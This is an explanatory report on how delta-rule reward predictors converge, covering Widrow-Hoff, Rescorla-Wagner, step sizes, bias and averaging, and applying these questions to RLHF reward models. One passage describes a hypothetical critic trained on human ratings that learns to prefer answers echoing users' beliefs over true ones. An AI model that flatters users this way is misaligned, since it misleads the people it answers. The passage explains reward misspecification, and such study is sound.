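# What Learned Reward Predictors Converge To

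## The delta rule and what it is supposed to learn

A learned reward predictor estimates, from past experience, how much reward to expect in a given situation. Psychologists use such predictors to model how an animal learns that a tone comes before food. Engineers build them into programs that learn to play games or control machines, and AI developers use a larger, related system, the reward model, to train language models. The simplest predictors follow the delta rule, which corrects each prediction by a fixed fraction of the difference between the predicted and actual reward. After enough corrections, the prediction usually approaches some value. Whether that value equals the reward the designer had in mind depends on several conditions, most of which appear even in the simplest case.

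### The rule

A reward is a number that expresses how good an outcome is, for example 1 when a machine pays out and 0 when it does not. The *intended reward* is the quantity that the designer or experimenter wants the predictor to estimate. The *training signal* is the number, label or comparison that the learner receives from a person or a measuring device. The two may be the same in a well-run laboratory, but they can differ.

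Let r stand for the training signal and V for the learner's current prediction of it. The *prediction error* is r − V, which is positive when the outcome was better than predicted and negative when it was worse. The *step size* α, which many authors call the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects at each update. For a learner that stores a single number, the whole rule is

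V ← V + α(r − V)

where the arrow means "replace the old value with". Take α = 0.1 and a starting prediction of 0. A reward of 1 raises the prediction to 0.1, a second reward of 1 raises it to 0.19, and a reward of 0 then lowers it to 0.171.

Most predictors have to give different answers in different situations. They describe each situation by a list of numbers x, the inputs, such as 1 if a light is on and 0 if it is off. The learner keeps one weight for each input, and its prediction is the weighted sum w·x: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. The delta rule then becomes

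w ← w + α(r − w·x)x

Each weight changes by the step size times the prediction error times its own input. Suppose a light and a bell are both on, their weights are 0.2 and 0.3, and a reward of 1 arrives. The prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.5, so with a step size of α = 0.1 both weights rise by 0.05, and the prediction for the same situation becomes 0.6. If the bell had been off, the prediction would have been 0.2, the error would have been 0.8, and only the light's weight would have risen, by 0.08. A learner whose only input always equals 1 is the same as the one-number learner.

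The many-input rule follows from an attempt to make the squared error small. Write the loss on a single observation as

L(w) = ½(r − w·x)²

The derivative of this loss with respect to the weight wᵢ is −(r − w·x)xᵢ, the slope of the loss as that weight changes. To reduce the loss, the learner moves each weight a small distance against the slope. Moving it by α times the slope gives exactly the change α(r − w·x)xᵢ, which is called a gradient step. The factor ½ in the loss cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square, though the step size could absorb that 2 instead. Each step uses the slope for one observation, while the designer normally cares about the average squared error over all of them. The single-observation slope is a noisy estimate of the slope of that average, but it is right on average if the observations are a fair sample.

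### Two origins

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his doctoral student Ted Hoff arrived at the rule while building a circuit that could classify patterns. Their paper *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960) describes the machine, named Adaline for "adaptive linear". An operator entered a geometric pattern on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches and set one more switch to the desired output. A meter showed the error, which was the desired output minus the machine's weighted sum. The operator adjusted all seventeen weights (one for each switch in the grid and one constant) by equal amounts, each in the direction that reduced the error, until the error for that pattern was zero.

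In the notation above, this procedure has a step size α of 1/17. Every Adaline input is +1 or −1, so the squared inputs sum to 17, and one update changes the prediction by 17α times the error, which here corrects the whole error. Widrow and Hoff calculated that the weights' average distance from their best values should shrink by a factor of about e, roughly 2.7, for every seventeen patterns. They noted that correcting only half the error each time would double the number of patterns needed.

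To measure the slope of the average squared error directly, an operator would have to present many patterns, average the squared errors, and repeat the work at slightly different weight settings. Widrow and Hoff showed that the slope for a single pattern is just −2 times the error times the input, and the operator can read the error off the meter. The machine needs no memory apart from the weights, but the weights are right only on average and keep fluctuating randomly around their best values.

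Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, psychologists at Yale, reached the same formula in 1972 with a different aim. They wanted to explain classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue such as a light precedes an outcome such as food. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) quotes their central idea: "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations". In the model, every cue has an associative strength, a number that measures how strongly it predicts the outcome, and each trial changes that strength in proportion to the surprise.

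Clark Hull, and later Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, had already written down error-correcting models of this sort. *PALMS* (2026), a paper on software for simulating conditioning, explains that the 1972 model was new in using a shared error. The earlier models compared the outcome with the strength of one cue alone, whereas Rescorla and Wagner compared it with the summed strength of every cue present. The sum accounts for blocking, a well-known experimental result. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a bell to the light, the animal learns little or nothing about the bell because the light already predicts the food in full, leaving no error to learn from.

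Barto and Sutton showed in *Psychological Review* the same year that the two equations are identical once their terms are matched. Associative strengths correspond to weights. An input is 1 if its cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The desired output is the full strength that the outcome can support if the outcome occurs, and 0 if it does not. Barto and Sutton found the match striking because the rules had such different purposes. Widrow and Hoff's rule was an algorithm for solving linear equations, and the interactions between cues that interested psychologists were an accidental by-product. The match requires one simplification. Rescorla and Wagner allowed a bright light to have a larger step size than a dim one, while Barto and Sutton gave every cue the same step size.

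The equivalence affected both fields. By 1995, according to Miller, Barnet and Grahame's *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, agreement with the conditioning model had become a benchmark for neural-network models of learning, and researchers often met it by building in the delta rule.

### Where the average prediction goes

Suppose now that a one-number learner receives a series of independent rewards, all with the same mean μ. Rearranging the rule shows that each new prediction is a blend of the old prediction and the latest reward:

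V_{t+1} = (1 − α)V_t + αr_{t+1}

Any single run depends on the luck of the draw, so it helps to ask for the average prediction over many runs, which mathematicians call the expected value and write E[V_t]. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and every reward has mean μ, so

E[V_{t+1}] = (1 − α)E[V_t] + αμ

Subtracting μ from both sides gives

E[V_{t+1}] − μ = (1 − α)(E[V_t] − μ)

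In words, each update multiplies the average gap between prediction and mean reward by 1 − α. After t updates from a starting prediction V_0, the gap is (1 − α)^t times its original size:

E[V_t] = μ + (1 − α)^t (V_0 − μ)

For any step size between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks towards zero and the average prediction approaches μ, wherever it began. This holds whenever every reward has the same mean. Independence affects how widely single runs scatter around the average, but not the average itself. If the reward is identical on every trial, there is no scatter and the formula describes each run exactly. *Beyond Rescorla-Wagner* (2020) treats conditioning with a single cue in this way, as a difference equation with a known solution.

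For example, if a machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.7. With a starting prediction of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the formula becomes E[V_t] = 0.7(1 − 0.9^t).

| Updates | Average prediction | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.413 |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.244 |
| 20 | 0.615 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.696 | 0.004 |

The gap halves about every six and a half updates. The machine never pays 0.7, so no single reward matches that prediction, but the corrections balance on average when V is 0.7. A payout then raises V by 0.03 and a failure to pay lowers it by 0.07. The machine pays seven times in ten, and 0.7 × 0.03 equals 0.3 × 0.07. The average correction is upward when V is below 0.7 and downward when it is above.

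The table also shows that the gains are largest at the start and shrink from then on. Barto and Sutton reported a consensus among experimenters that real conditioning curves begin slowly and speed up before they level off. This mismatch counts against the delta rule as a full description of animal learning, but it doesn't change what the rule converges to.

### Four questions about any predictor

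The payout machine is a case in which everything goes well, and it is easy to credit the delta rule with more than the derivation proves. The good result rests on the answers to four separate questions:

1. Does the learner settle?
2. What value does it settle on?
3. Is that value the expected training signal?
4. Is the expected training signal the intended reward?

For the payout machine, the average prediction converges to μ, which is defined as the expected training signal. The prediction in a single run keeps fluctuating around μ. The algebra does not show that the average prediction converges to the intended reward, because the intended reward does not appear in it.

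A learner can settle on a value that is not the expected training signal. Suppose one machine pays with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8, and a predictor cannot tell them apart because its only input is a constant 1. If the two machines come up equally often, the average prediction converges to 0.5, which is the best single number in the least-squares sense but is wrong for both machines.

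A predictor can also match its training signal perfectly and still be wrong about the intended reward. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a dispenser delivers food, and the true frequency is 0.7. The learner's signal comes from a counter that misses one delivery in seven, so it registers food on 60 per cent of trials and the average prediction goes to 0.6. Running the experiment for longer brings the average closer to 0.6, and a smaller step size reduces the scatter of single runs around the same wrong number. The prediction errors don't reveal the fault, because they average zero at 0.6, as they would at 0.7 with a working counter. To find it, the experimenter has to check the counter against the food delivered.

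### The same questions for reward models

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the standard formal definition of a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is what the model writes next. A *reward model* is a trained network that scores outputs, and developers use its scores to train or select a policy. During training, the language model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

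Developers train a reward model because they cannot write down the intended reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as a proxy objective that replaces the environment, which in ordinary reinforcement learning supplies the reward, such as the score in a game. Lambert also calls records of human preferences a "proxy signal", because nobody can state precisely what people want from a model's output. In this report, those records are the training signal, and what people want is the intended reward.

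A modern reward model is far more complicated than a weighted sum, and it commonly learns from comparisons between two replies instead of numerical rewards, using an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model. Training still makes small corrections to reduce the mismatch between prediction and label, so the same four questions apply. Even if training settles and the scores reproduce the raters' average judgements exactly, those judgements may not measure what the developers care about.

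The essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of a chatbot with a component, the critic, that learns from scratch to predict human ratings. (The essay stresses that current language models do not work this way.) The developers want honest answers, and raters mark down answers they can see are false, so the critic may begin by scoring honesty highly. But raters also reward falsehoods they fail to notice, and sometimes penalise true statements they believe are false. "Say what the user believes" is about as simple to learn as "say what is true", and it predicts the ratings better.

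An invented example shows how far the learned values can end up from the intended ones. Suppose users hold correct beliefs on four questions out of five, and rate an answer 1 if it agrees with them and 0 if it does not. Always telling the truth then earns an average rating of 0.8, and always echoing the user earns 1. If a delta-rule learner keeps one running estimate for each style of answer, its estimates converge on average to those values. But if the intended reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, the correct values are 1 for truthfulness and 0.8 for echoing. The learner has estimated its training signal without bias and still ranked the two styles in the wrong order, and more ratings from the same users would only reinforce that order.

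## How the step size determines whether learning settles

In any single run, the prediction for the payout machine keeps changing, because a fixed step size gives the thousandth reward the same weight when it arrives as the first. The prediction can settle only if the step size shrinks over time.

### Shrinking steps

The most familiar shrinking schedule produces the ordinary average. Let the step size at the nth update be 1/n. Then

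V_n = V_{n−1} + (1/n)(r_n − V_{n−1}) = ((n − 1)V_{n−1} + r_n)/n

If V_{n−1} is the average of the first n − 1 rewards, then their sum is (n − 1)V_{n−1}, and a step of size 1/n toward the nth reward makes V_n the average of the first n. The first step has size 1, so the first reward completely replaces the starting prediction. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1 give predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.667 and 0.75. If the rewards are independent and have the same mean, the prediction converges to that mean by the law of large numbers.

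In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed that many other schedules work too. Their method, stochastic approximation, solves an equation using only noisy measurements. The delta rule is an instance of it, and the equation it solves is "the average correction equals zero". Classical proofs of convergence, as Huo, Chen and Xie (2022), in *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, recount, assume that the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on satisfy

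α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞

α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

If the steps sum to infinity, the average prediction can reach the mean reward from any starting point. Each update multiplies the average gap between prediction and mean reward by 1 − α_n, and for steps below 1 the product of these factors approaches zero only if the steps sum to infinity. Suppose the steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which sum to about 0.645. The factors are then 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is 1/2. If the mean reward is 0.7 and the learner starts at 0, its prediction still settles, but its average converges to 0.35, half the mean reward.

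The finite sum of squares limits the effect of noise in the rewards. A reward with variance σ² adds α_n²σ² to the variance of the prediction at update n, and later updates shrink that contribution. If the squares have a finite sum, the total noise added after update n becomes negligible as n grows, so the prediction settles within a single run. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645. Constant steps fail the condition on the squares because both sums are infinite.

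The conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Steps of 1/√n break the condition on the squares, yet for the one-number learner the variance of the prediction still falls towards zero, roughly as σ²/(2√n). *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2018) notes that steps of order 1/√n, combined with averaging of the successive estimates, did better in theory and in practice than steps of order 1/n, which proved fragile on problems where the loss is much flatter in some directions than in others.

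### Constant steps

Many practitioners keep the step size constant. Dieuleveut and colleagues give several reasons: there is only one number to choose, the effect of the starting point fades exponentially, and a prediction within 0.1 per cent of the best one is often good enough. However, a constant step size leaves a permanent spread in the predictions.

For independent rewards with variance σ², the size of the spread follows from the formula V_{t+1} = (1 − α)V_t + αr_{t+1}. The old prediction depends only on past rewards, so it is independent of the new one and the two variances add:

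Var(V_{t+1}) = (1 − α)²Var(V_t) + α²σ²

Once the variance has stopped changing, it has the same value s² on both sides. Then s²(2α − α²) = α²σ², and so

s² = σ²α/(2 − α)

At this point the predictions follow a stationary distribution. Each update still changes the prediction, but the probability of finding it in any given range stays the same. In *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, Yuille (2005) derived the same expression for a yes-or-no outcome, using a variant of the conditioning rule that updates a cue's weight only when the cue appears alone.

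The payout machine's rewards have variance σ² = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An ordinary average of n rewards has variance σ²/n, so a learner with constant step size α is about as accurate as an average of (2 − α)/α rewards, however long it runs.

| Step size | Standard deviation of the prediction | Equivalent number of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 199 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 1 |

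The variance does not determine the shape of the distribution, which can be surprising. Suppose a machine pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the step size is also 1/2. After many updates the prediction is

V_t = r_t/2 + r_{t−1}/4 + r_{t−2}/8 + …

The prediction is a number written in binary, with the rewards as its digits and the latest reward first. Each digit is a fair coin toss, so the prediction's distribution converges to the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 1/12, in agreement with the formula. At a random moment, the learner's prediction is as likely to be near 0.05 as near 0.5.

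As the steps get smaller, the prediction becomes a sum of many small contributions, and its distribution usually approaches a normal distribution with a width of order √α. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, showed that the stationary distribution, rescaled by dividing by √α, differs from a normal one by at most order √α log(1/α). Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, improved this bound to order √α and showed that no better rate is possible in general. The √α width requires the loss to rise like a parabola around its minimum. For flatter losses, Wang and colleagues find a different scale and limiting shape, though their error bound for that case relies on unproved assumptions.

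Simulations only partly support the normal approximation. In *Asymptotics of Gradient-based Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Mukherjee and Fine trained a network with a single adjustable weight at eight combinations of step size and noise. All eight passed a general test of fit to a normal distribution, but only four passed both more specific tests, one for lopsidedness and one for the weight of the tails. The only combination that failed both had the smallest step size, 0.1, where the approximation should be most accurate.

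### When the steps are too large

For the one-number learner, any constant step size between 0 and 2 gives a stable result. With several inputs, the limit depends on how large the inputs are. Let R be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ, and let w* be the weights with the smallest average squared error. If successive observations are independent, the current weights carry no information about the next input, and averaging the delta rule gives

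E[w_{t+1}] − w* = (I − αR)(E[w_t] − w*)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The matrix R has special directions, called eigenvectors, along which it merely rescales. The scaling factor λ, the eigenvalue, is the average squared size of the input along that direction. Each update therefore multiplies the average gap along an eigenvector by 1 − αλ. The gap shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and it has to do so in every direction, so the step size must satisfy

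0 < α < 2/λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. One step size has to serve all directions, which makes learning slow when the eigenvalues are very unequal. If the largest is 100 times the smallest, no stable step size can close more than 2 per cent of the gap per update in the slowest direction.

This bound guarantees only that the average over many runs converges. Yuille analysed a single weight that follows w ← aw + b, where a and b are random, and showed that its variance stays finite only if the average of a² is below 1. For the delta rule with one input, a is 1 − αx², and the condition becomes

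α < 2E[x²]/E[x⁴]

If an input x equals 1 or 2 with equal probability, the average of x² is 2.5, so the average weight converges for any step size below 0.8. The average of x⁴ is 8.5, so the variance is finite only for step sizes below 0.588. At α = 0.65, an input of 1 multiplies the gap by 0.35 and an input of 2 multiplies it by −1.6. These multipliers average −0.625, so the average gap shrinks toward zero. Their squares average 1.34, so the average squared gap grows by about a third at each update. The instability doesn't show in the average gap because large positive gaps in some runs cancel large negative gaps in others.

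A step size small enough for the average weights to converge can still be too large to keep their variance finite. Widrow and Hoff's Adaline machine had seventeen inputs, each +1 or −1. If sixteen vary independently, with both signs equally likely, and one is constant, R is the identity matrix and the average weights converge for any step size α below 2. But each update changes the prediction for the pattern it was made on by 17α times the error, and the variance stays finite only if α is below 2/17.

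Even with a stable step size, random movement of the weights adds to the prediction error. Widrow called the extra average squared error, as a fraction of the smallest achievable, the *misadjustment*. For small steps it is roughly α/2 times the average sum of the squared inputs. For the one-number learner it is exactly α/(2 − α), or about 5 per cent at α = 0.1. For the Adaline with these inputs, and with noise independent of them, it is 17α/(2 − 17α). Correcting the whole error on each pattern, with α = 1/17, gives a misadjustment of 1, so the average squared error is twice the smallest achievable. Correcting half the error on each pattern reduces the misadjustment to a third, but learning takes about twice as many patterns.

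### When the average itself is off

The *asymptotic bias* is the gap between the mean of the stationary distribution and the solution the rule is meant to find. It is zero for a linear predictor with independent data. In the stationary state the average correction is zero, so the average of xr equals the average of x(w·x). Because the current weights are independent of the next input, the second average equals R times E[w]. The mean weights therefore solve the same equation as w* and do not depend on the step size. If the data are not independent or the correction is not linear in the weights, the bias is generally nonzero.

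Data that arrive in sequence are often correlated. For example, a robot crossing a room records similar readings from one moment to the next. For a small case, suppose the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the reward is always 1. A weight of 1 fits the smaller input, and a weight of 0.5 fits the larger one. The least-squares weight is E[xr]/E[x²] = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the average weight converges to exactly this value when the inputs are drawn independently.

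If the inputs alternate between 1 and 2, the weight converges to a *limit cycle*, a repeating sequence of values. Solving the two updates together gives a weight of (3 − 2α)/(5 − 4α) after each input of 1 and (3 − 4α)/(5 − 4α) after each input of 2. At α = 0.1 these are 0.609 and 0.565, with an average of 0.587. At α = 0.05 the average is 0.594, so halving the step size roughly halves the bias.

The bias arises because the input of 2 always comes just after the input of 1 has raised the weight, so it makes a larger downward correction than it would from an average weight. The input of 1 likewise comes after the weight has been lowered, so it makes a larger upward correction. But these extra corrections scale with the square of the input, so the downward one is about four times as large and the net bias is downward.

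The same thing happens whenever a program cycles through a fixed set of examples in a fixed order and updates the weights after each one. With small enough steps, the weights enter a limit cycle whose excess squared error shrinks in proportion to α². A program that adds up the corrections for the whole set before changing the weights avoids the cycle and can settle exactly on the least-squares solution. But its combined step must still be small enough for stability, and it may converge slowly.

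Huo and colleagues studied linear rules whose data come from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. They proved that if the chain gradually forgets its starting state, the bias equals the step size α times a fixed vector, plus terms of order α² and smaller. Longer-lasting correlations can make the bias larger. In one simulation with 100 million updates, the long-run error of the averaged weights was roughly proportional to the step size. The error fell when they weakened the correlations, and approached zero with independent data. Using only every tenth observation cuts the bias by a factor of ten, but has much the same overall effect as dividing the step size by ten. Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, found the same order of bias for smooth non-linear rules, including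 cases where the data depend on the learner.

Huo and colleagues show that the bias is zero, even with correlated inputs, if the reward is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise with mean zero. In the alternating example, a reward of 0.6x would remove the bias, because a weight of 0.6 would fit both inputs and their order would not matter. A one-number learner's long-run average is also unbiased when rewards are correlated, because its input is constant.

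When the average correction is a curved function of the learned value, that value is biased even if the data are independent. Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that the bias is zero for a quadratic loss and generally of order α, the step size, for other smooth losses. Suppose a learner stores a number u and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Its update is u ← u + α(r − p), where r is 1 if the machine pays and 0 if it doesn't. For a machine that pays with probability 0.7, the correct value u* is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. The logistic curve flattens as u rises above zero, so the average correction is weaker when u is 0.2 too high than when it is 0.2 too low. As a result, the learner spends more time above u* than below it.

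A Taylor expansion gives the size of the effect. Write f for the average loss, f′, f″ and f‴ for its first three derivatives, and s² for the stationary variance of u. The average slope is zero in the stationary state, so

0 = E[f′(u)] ≈ f″(u*)(E[u] − u*) + ½f‴(u*)s²

For this learner, s² is about α/2 and the bias in u is about 0.1α, or 0.01 when α = 0.1. The standard deviation of u at that step size is about 0.22, so the bias would be hard to notice in a single prediction. Averaging p instead of u gives exactly 0.7, with no bias, because the average of r − p has to be zero.

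A kink in the average correction makes the bias much larger. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA*, illustrate this with a rule for a single number θ:

θ ← θ + α(−½|θ| − θ + x)

where x is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Without noise, θ would settle at 0. The average correction is −1.5αθ when θ is positive and −0.5αθ when it is negative, so θ returns from above three times as fast as from below. As a result it spends more time below zero and strays further in that direction.

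The noise spreads θ over a width of order √α, and the three-to-one imbalance stays the same however narrow the spread becomes. This shifts the mean by about −0.34√α for small steps, so cutting the step size to a quarter only halves the bias. With a smooth curve, the imbalance between the two sides also shrinks in proportion to √α, because a short enough piece of the curve is nearly straight. Multiplied by the √α width, this gives a bias of order α. Adding a constant to the rule in the example, so that θ settles away from the kink, also removes the √α term.

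Kinks of this kind occur in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action and uses the highest of these estimates in its training signal. Taking a maximum creates a kink wherever two estimates tie for highest. Zhang and Xie showed that if every state has a single best action, the rule is linear near the solution and the bias is at most of order α. If two actions tie for best in some state, the bias is of order √α, provided that each action leaves some uncertainty about the next state's value. Their result covers correlated data, whereas the 2024 theorem assumed independent data.

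### Averaging and extrapolation

A designer can keep the speed of constant steps and still remove most of the error they cause. The simplest remedy, called *iterate averaging* or Polyak-Ruppert averaging, is to report the average of many successive predictions instead of the latest one. For the one-number learner, adding up n updates and rearranging gives

average prediction = average reward − (V_n − V_0)/(αn)

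The last term shrinks as n grows, so for any step size the averaged prediction becomes as accurate as the ordinary average of the rewards. In practice the designer often leaves the first half of the run out of the average, because early predictions still reflect the starting point.

Averaging the weights removes the fluctuations but does not reduce the asymptotic bias. In the alternating example with α = 0.1, the average is 0.587 no matter how long the run is. For correlated data in general, Huo and colleagues found that the variance of the averaged weights falls in proportion to one over the number of updates, until most of the remaining error is bias.

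*Richardson-Romberg extrapolation* removes the largest part of the bias by combining runs with different step sizes. Suppose the bias is αB plus smaller terms, where B is unknown. A run at step size α averages w* + αB, and a run at 2α averages w* + 2αB. Twice the first average minus the second is

2(w* + αB) − (w* + 2αB) = w*

so the unknown B cancels and only terms of order α² remain. In the alternating example, the averages are 0.5938 at α = 0.05 and 0.5870 at α = 0.1, and the combination gives 0.6005. Its error is less than a tenth of that at the smaller step size alone.

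The right way to combine runs depends on how the bias varies with the step size. Zhang and Xie give weights for each case, and a combination of three runs for designers who do not know which case applies.

| Leading bias | Weight on the run at α | Weight at 2α | Weight at 4α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order α | 2 | −1 | not needed |
| Order √α | 2 + √2 | −(1 + √2) | not needed |
| Unknown | 4 + 2√2 | −(4 + 3√2) | 1 + √2 |

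They tested these on two small decision problems, one with tied actions and one without. Weights chosen for the wrong kind of bias helped only a little in the problem with ties and could increase the error in the one without. The three-run combination substantially reduced the long-run error in both.

The large weights can also amplify noise. If each run used separate data and the three averages were equally noisy, the combination would have about 120 times the variance of a single average. Huo and colleagues instead use the same data for every run, so the averages share most of their noise. Because the weights sum to 1, combining the averages leaves this shared noise at its original size.

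Neither remedy can correct a faulty training signal, such as the one from the food counter that misses deliveries.

### Rewards that drift

These results assume that the mean reward stays constant. If it changes, the shrinking steps that let a learner settle also keep it from adjusting quickly. Suppose the payout probability jumps after 1,000 trials. A learner with steps of 1/n needs another 1,000 trials to move halfway to the new value, because old and new rewards then carry equal weight in its average. With a constant step size of 0.1, the average prediction covers half the distance in about seven trials, however long the learner has been running.

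A steady drift shows the trade-off more exactly. Suppose the mean reward rises by d on every trial. With a constant step size, the gap between the prediction and the mean of the next reward grows until each correction closes as much of it as the drift opens. On average a correction closes α times the gap, so the lag settles at d/α. The fluctuations around that lagging value have variance σ²α/(2 − α), as before. The average squared distance from the true mean is therefore

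(d/α)² + σ²α/(2 − α)

Reducing the step size increases the lag but reduces the noise. The figures below are for a reward with a variance of 0.21, like the payout machine's, and a drift of 0.001 per trial.

| Step size | Lag | Standard deviation of the noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.265 | 0.265 |

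The best constant step size for small drifts is approximately the cube root of 4d²/σ², which is 0.027 here. Steps of 1/n would eventually do worse than any of these, because an ordinary average lags by about half the total drift so far, and this lag grows without limit.

If the mean instead wanders at random, with independent changes of variance q on each trial, the best step size is roughly √q/σ. This is about 0.02 for a mean that moves by about 0.01 per trial, with the same reward variance of 0.21. Both formulas depend on how fast the reward changes, which the designer may have to estimate from the prediction errors. A long run of errors with the same sign suggests that the step size is too small. Iterate averaging makes the lag worse because it mixes in predictions made when the mean reward was further from its current value.

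## What the weights converge to when several inputs share one error

With independent data and a small enough step size, a linear predictor's average weights converge to w*, the weights with the smallest average squared error. That error may still be large if no weighted sum of the inputs can match the expected reward.

### The least-squares limit

At w* the average correction is zero:

E[(r − w·x)x] = 0

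This is one equation per input. For an input that marks the presence of a cue, the equation requires the prediction errors on trials with that cue to average zero. Errors on individual kinds of trial can remain large as long as they cancel. Multiplying out gives

E[xxᵀ]w = E[xr]

where E[xxᵀ] is the matrix R of average products from the stability calculation. If R has an inverse, these equations have exactly one solution. If training never separates some of the inputs, many sets of weights solve them equally well.

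To see what the solution predicts, write m(x) for the expected reward when the inputs are x. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(r − w·x)²] = E[(r − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − w·x)²]

The cross term vanishes because r − m(x) averages zero for every x. The first part is noise in the reward, which no choice of weights can reduce. The weights affect only the second part, so w* gives the weighted sum closest to m(x), counting each squared gap in proportion to how often that x occurs. This closest approximation is called the *projection* of m onto the features. In geometry, the shortest line from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle. The equivalent condition here is E[(r − w·x)x] = 0, which means that the product of the error and each input averages zero.

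If m(x) is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, the second part can fall to zero. The prediction then equals the expected reward for every input that occurs in training, no matter how often each one occurs. If m(x) is not a weighted sum, some predictions stay wrong however long training lasts, and the frequencies of the inputs determine how the error is distributed. Changing the mix of training data then changes the limit, even if the reward for each input stays the same.

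### One cue and a background

An experimenter rarely presents a cue in isolation. The cage, the room and the time of day are there on every trial, and models of conditioning represent them by a background input that always equals 1. Suppose reward follows with probability 0.8 when a light is on and 0.3 when it is off. Let w₀ be the background's weight, w₁ the light's weight, and q the fraction of trials with the light on. The two equations are

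w₀ + qw₁ = 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q)

q(w₀ + w₁) = 0.8q

The second equation gives w₀ + w₁ = 0.8. Substituting this into the first gives w₀ = 0.3, so w₁ = 0.5. The fraction q drops out because two weights can always match the expected rewards for these two situations exactly.

The light's weight is the difference between the two reward probabilities. Psychologists call this difference the *contingency* and write it ΔP:

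ΔP = P(reward | cue) − P(reward | no cue)

A learner that follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule therefore learns the contingency without counting trials or storing a probability. This result assumes that the step size is the same for rewards and non-rewards.

Danks (2003) extended the analysis to several cues in *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. The relevant quantity is then the conditional ΔP, which compares trials with and without a cue while the other cues stay the same. According to Griffiths, Danks and Tenenbaum in *Dynamic Causal Learning*, the weights converge to the conditional ΔP exactly when the conditional ΔP theory makes a prediction. The theory makes one when the data allow at least one such comparison and all the available comparisons agree, meaning that the cue adds the same amount to the expected reward whichever other cues are present.

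Baker, Vallee-Tourangeau and Murphy (2000), in *Asymptotic judgment of cause in a relative validity paradigm*, had students watch tanks cross a minefield in a video game. There were two cues to a tank's survival, camouflage that the students could apply and a spotter plane that sometimes flew with the tank. Three versions of the first experiment differed only in the plane's role. In all three, tanks survived 75 per cent of the time with camouflage and 25 per cent without, so the overall ΔP for camouflage was 0.5.

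| Plane's relation to safety | Background weight | Camouflage weight | Plane weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tank survives only with the plane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tank survives only without the plane | 1 | 0 | −1 |

These are the weights in the limit. In the last two rows, the plane's presence or absence fully determines survival, which leaves nothing for the camouflage to predict. The students' ratings of the camouflage fell in both cases, and the fall persisted over 120 trials. However, the ratings fell more when the plane signalled safety than when it signalled danger, even though the limits are equal.

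A second experiment produced a clearer mismatch. Tanks now survived half the time with camouflage and never without it, and the plane was present exactly when a tank did not survive. The camouflage's weight should again converge to 0, yet students rated the camouflage higher than in the control version. Baker and colleagues note that the model can produce such a rise early in training. However, they had chosen 120 trials because ratings in their previous work had levelled off within 20, and the rise was still present after all 120.

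### Causes that do not add

In many systems two causes together do less than the sum of their separate effects. If each of two switches turns on a lamp half the time, pressing both cannot turn it on more than once. A common model for this is the *noisy-or*, in which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the outcome. With strengths ω₁ and ω₂, both causes fail with probability (1 − ω₁)(1 − ω₂), so the outcome occurs with probability

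ω₁ + ω₂ − ω₁ω₂

Yuille proved in 2005 that the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule recovers causal strengths on average when the causes' effects add, but not when they combine as a noisy-or. For example, suppose two causes each have strength 0.5, there is no background cause, and the first cause alone, the second alone and the pair occur equally often. The average update to each weight is then zero when (0.5 − w) + (0.75 − 2w) = 0, which gives w = 0.417 instead of 0.5.

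| Causes present | True probability | Prediction in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.833 |

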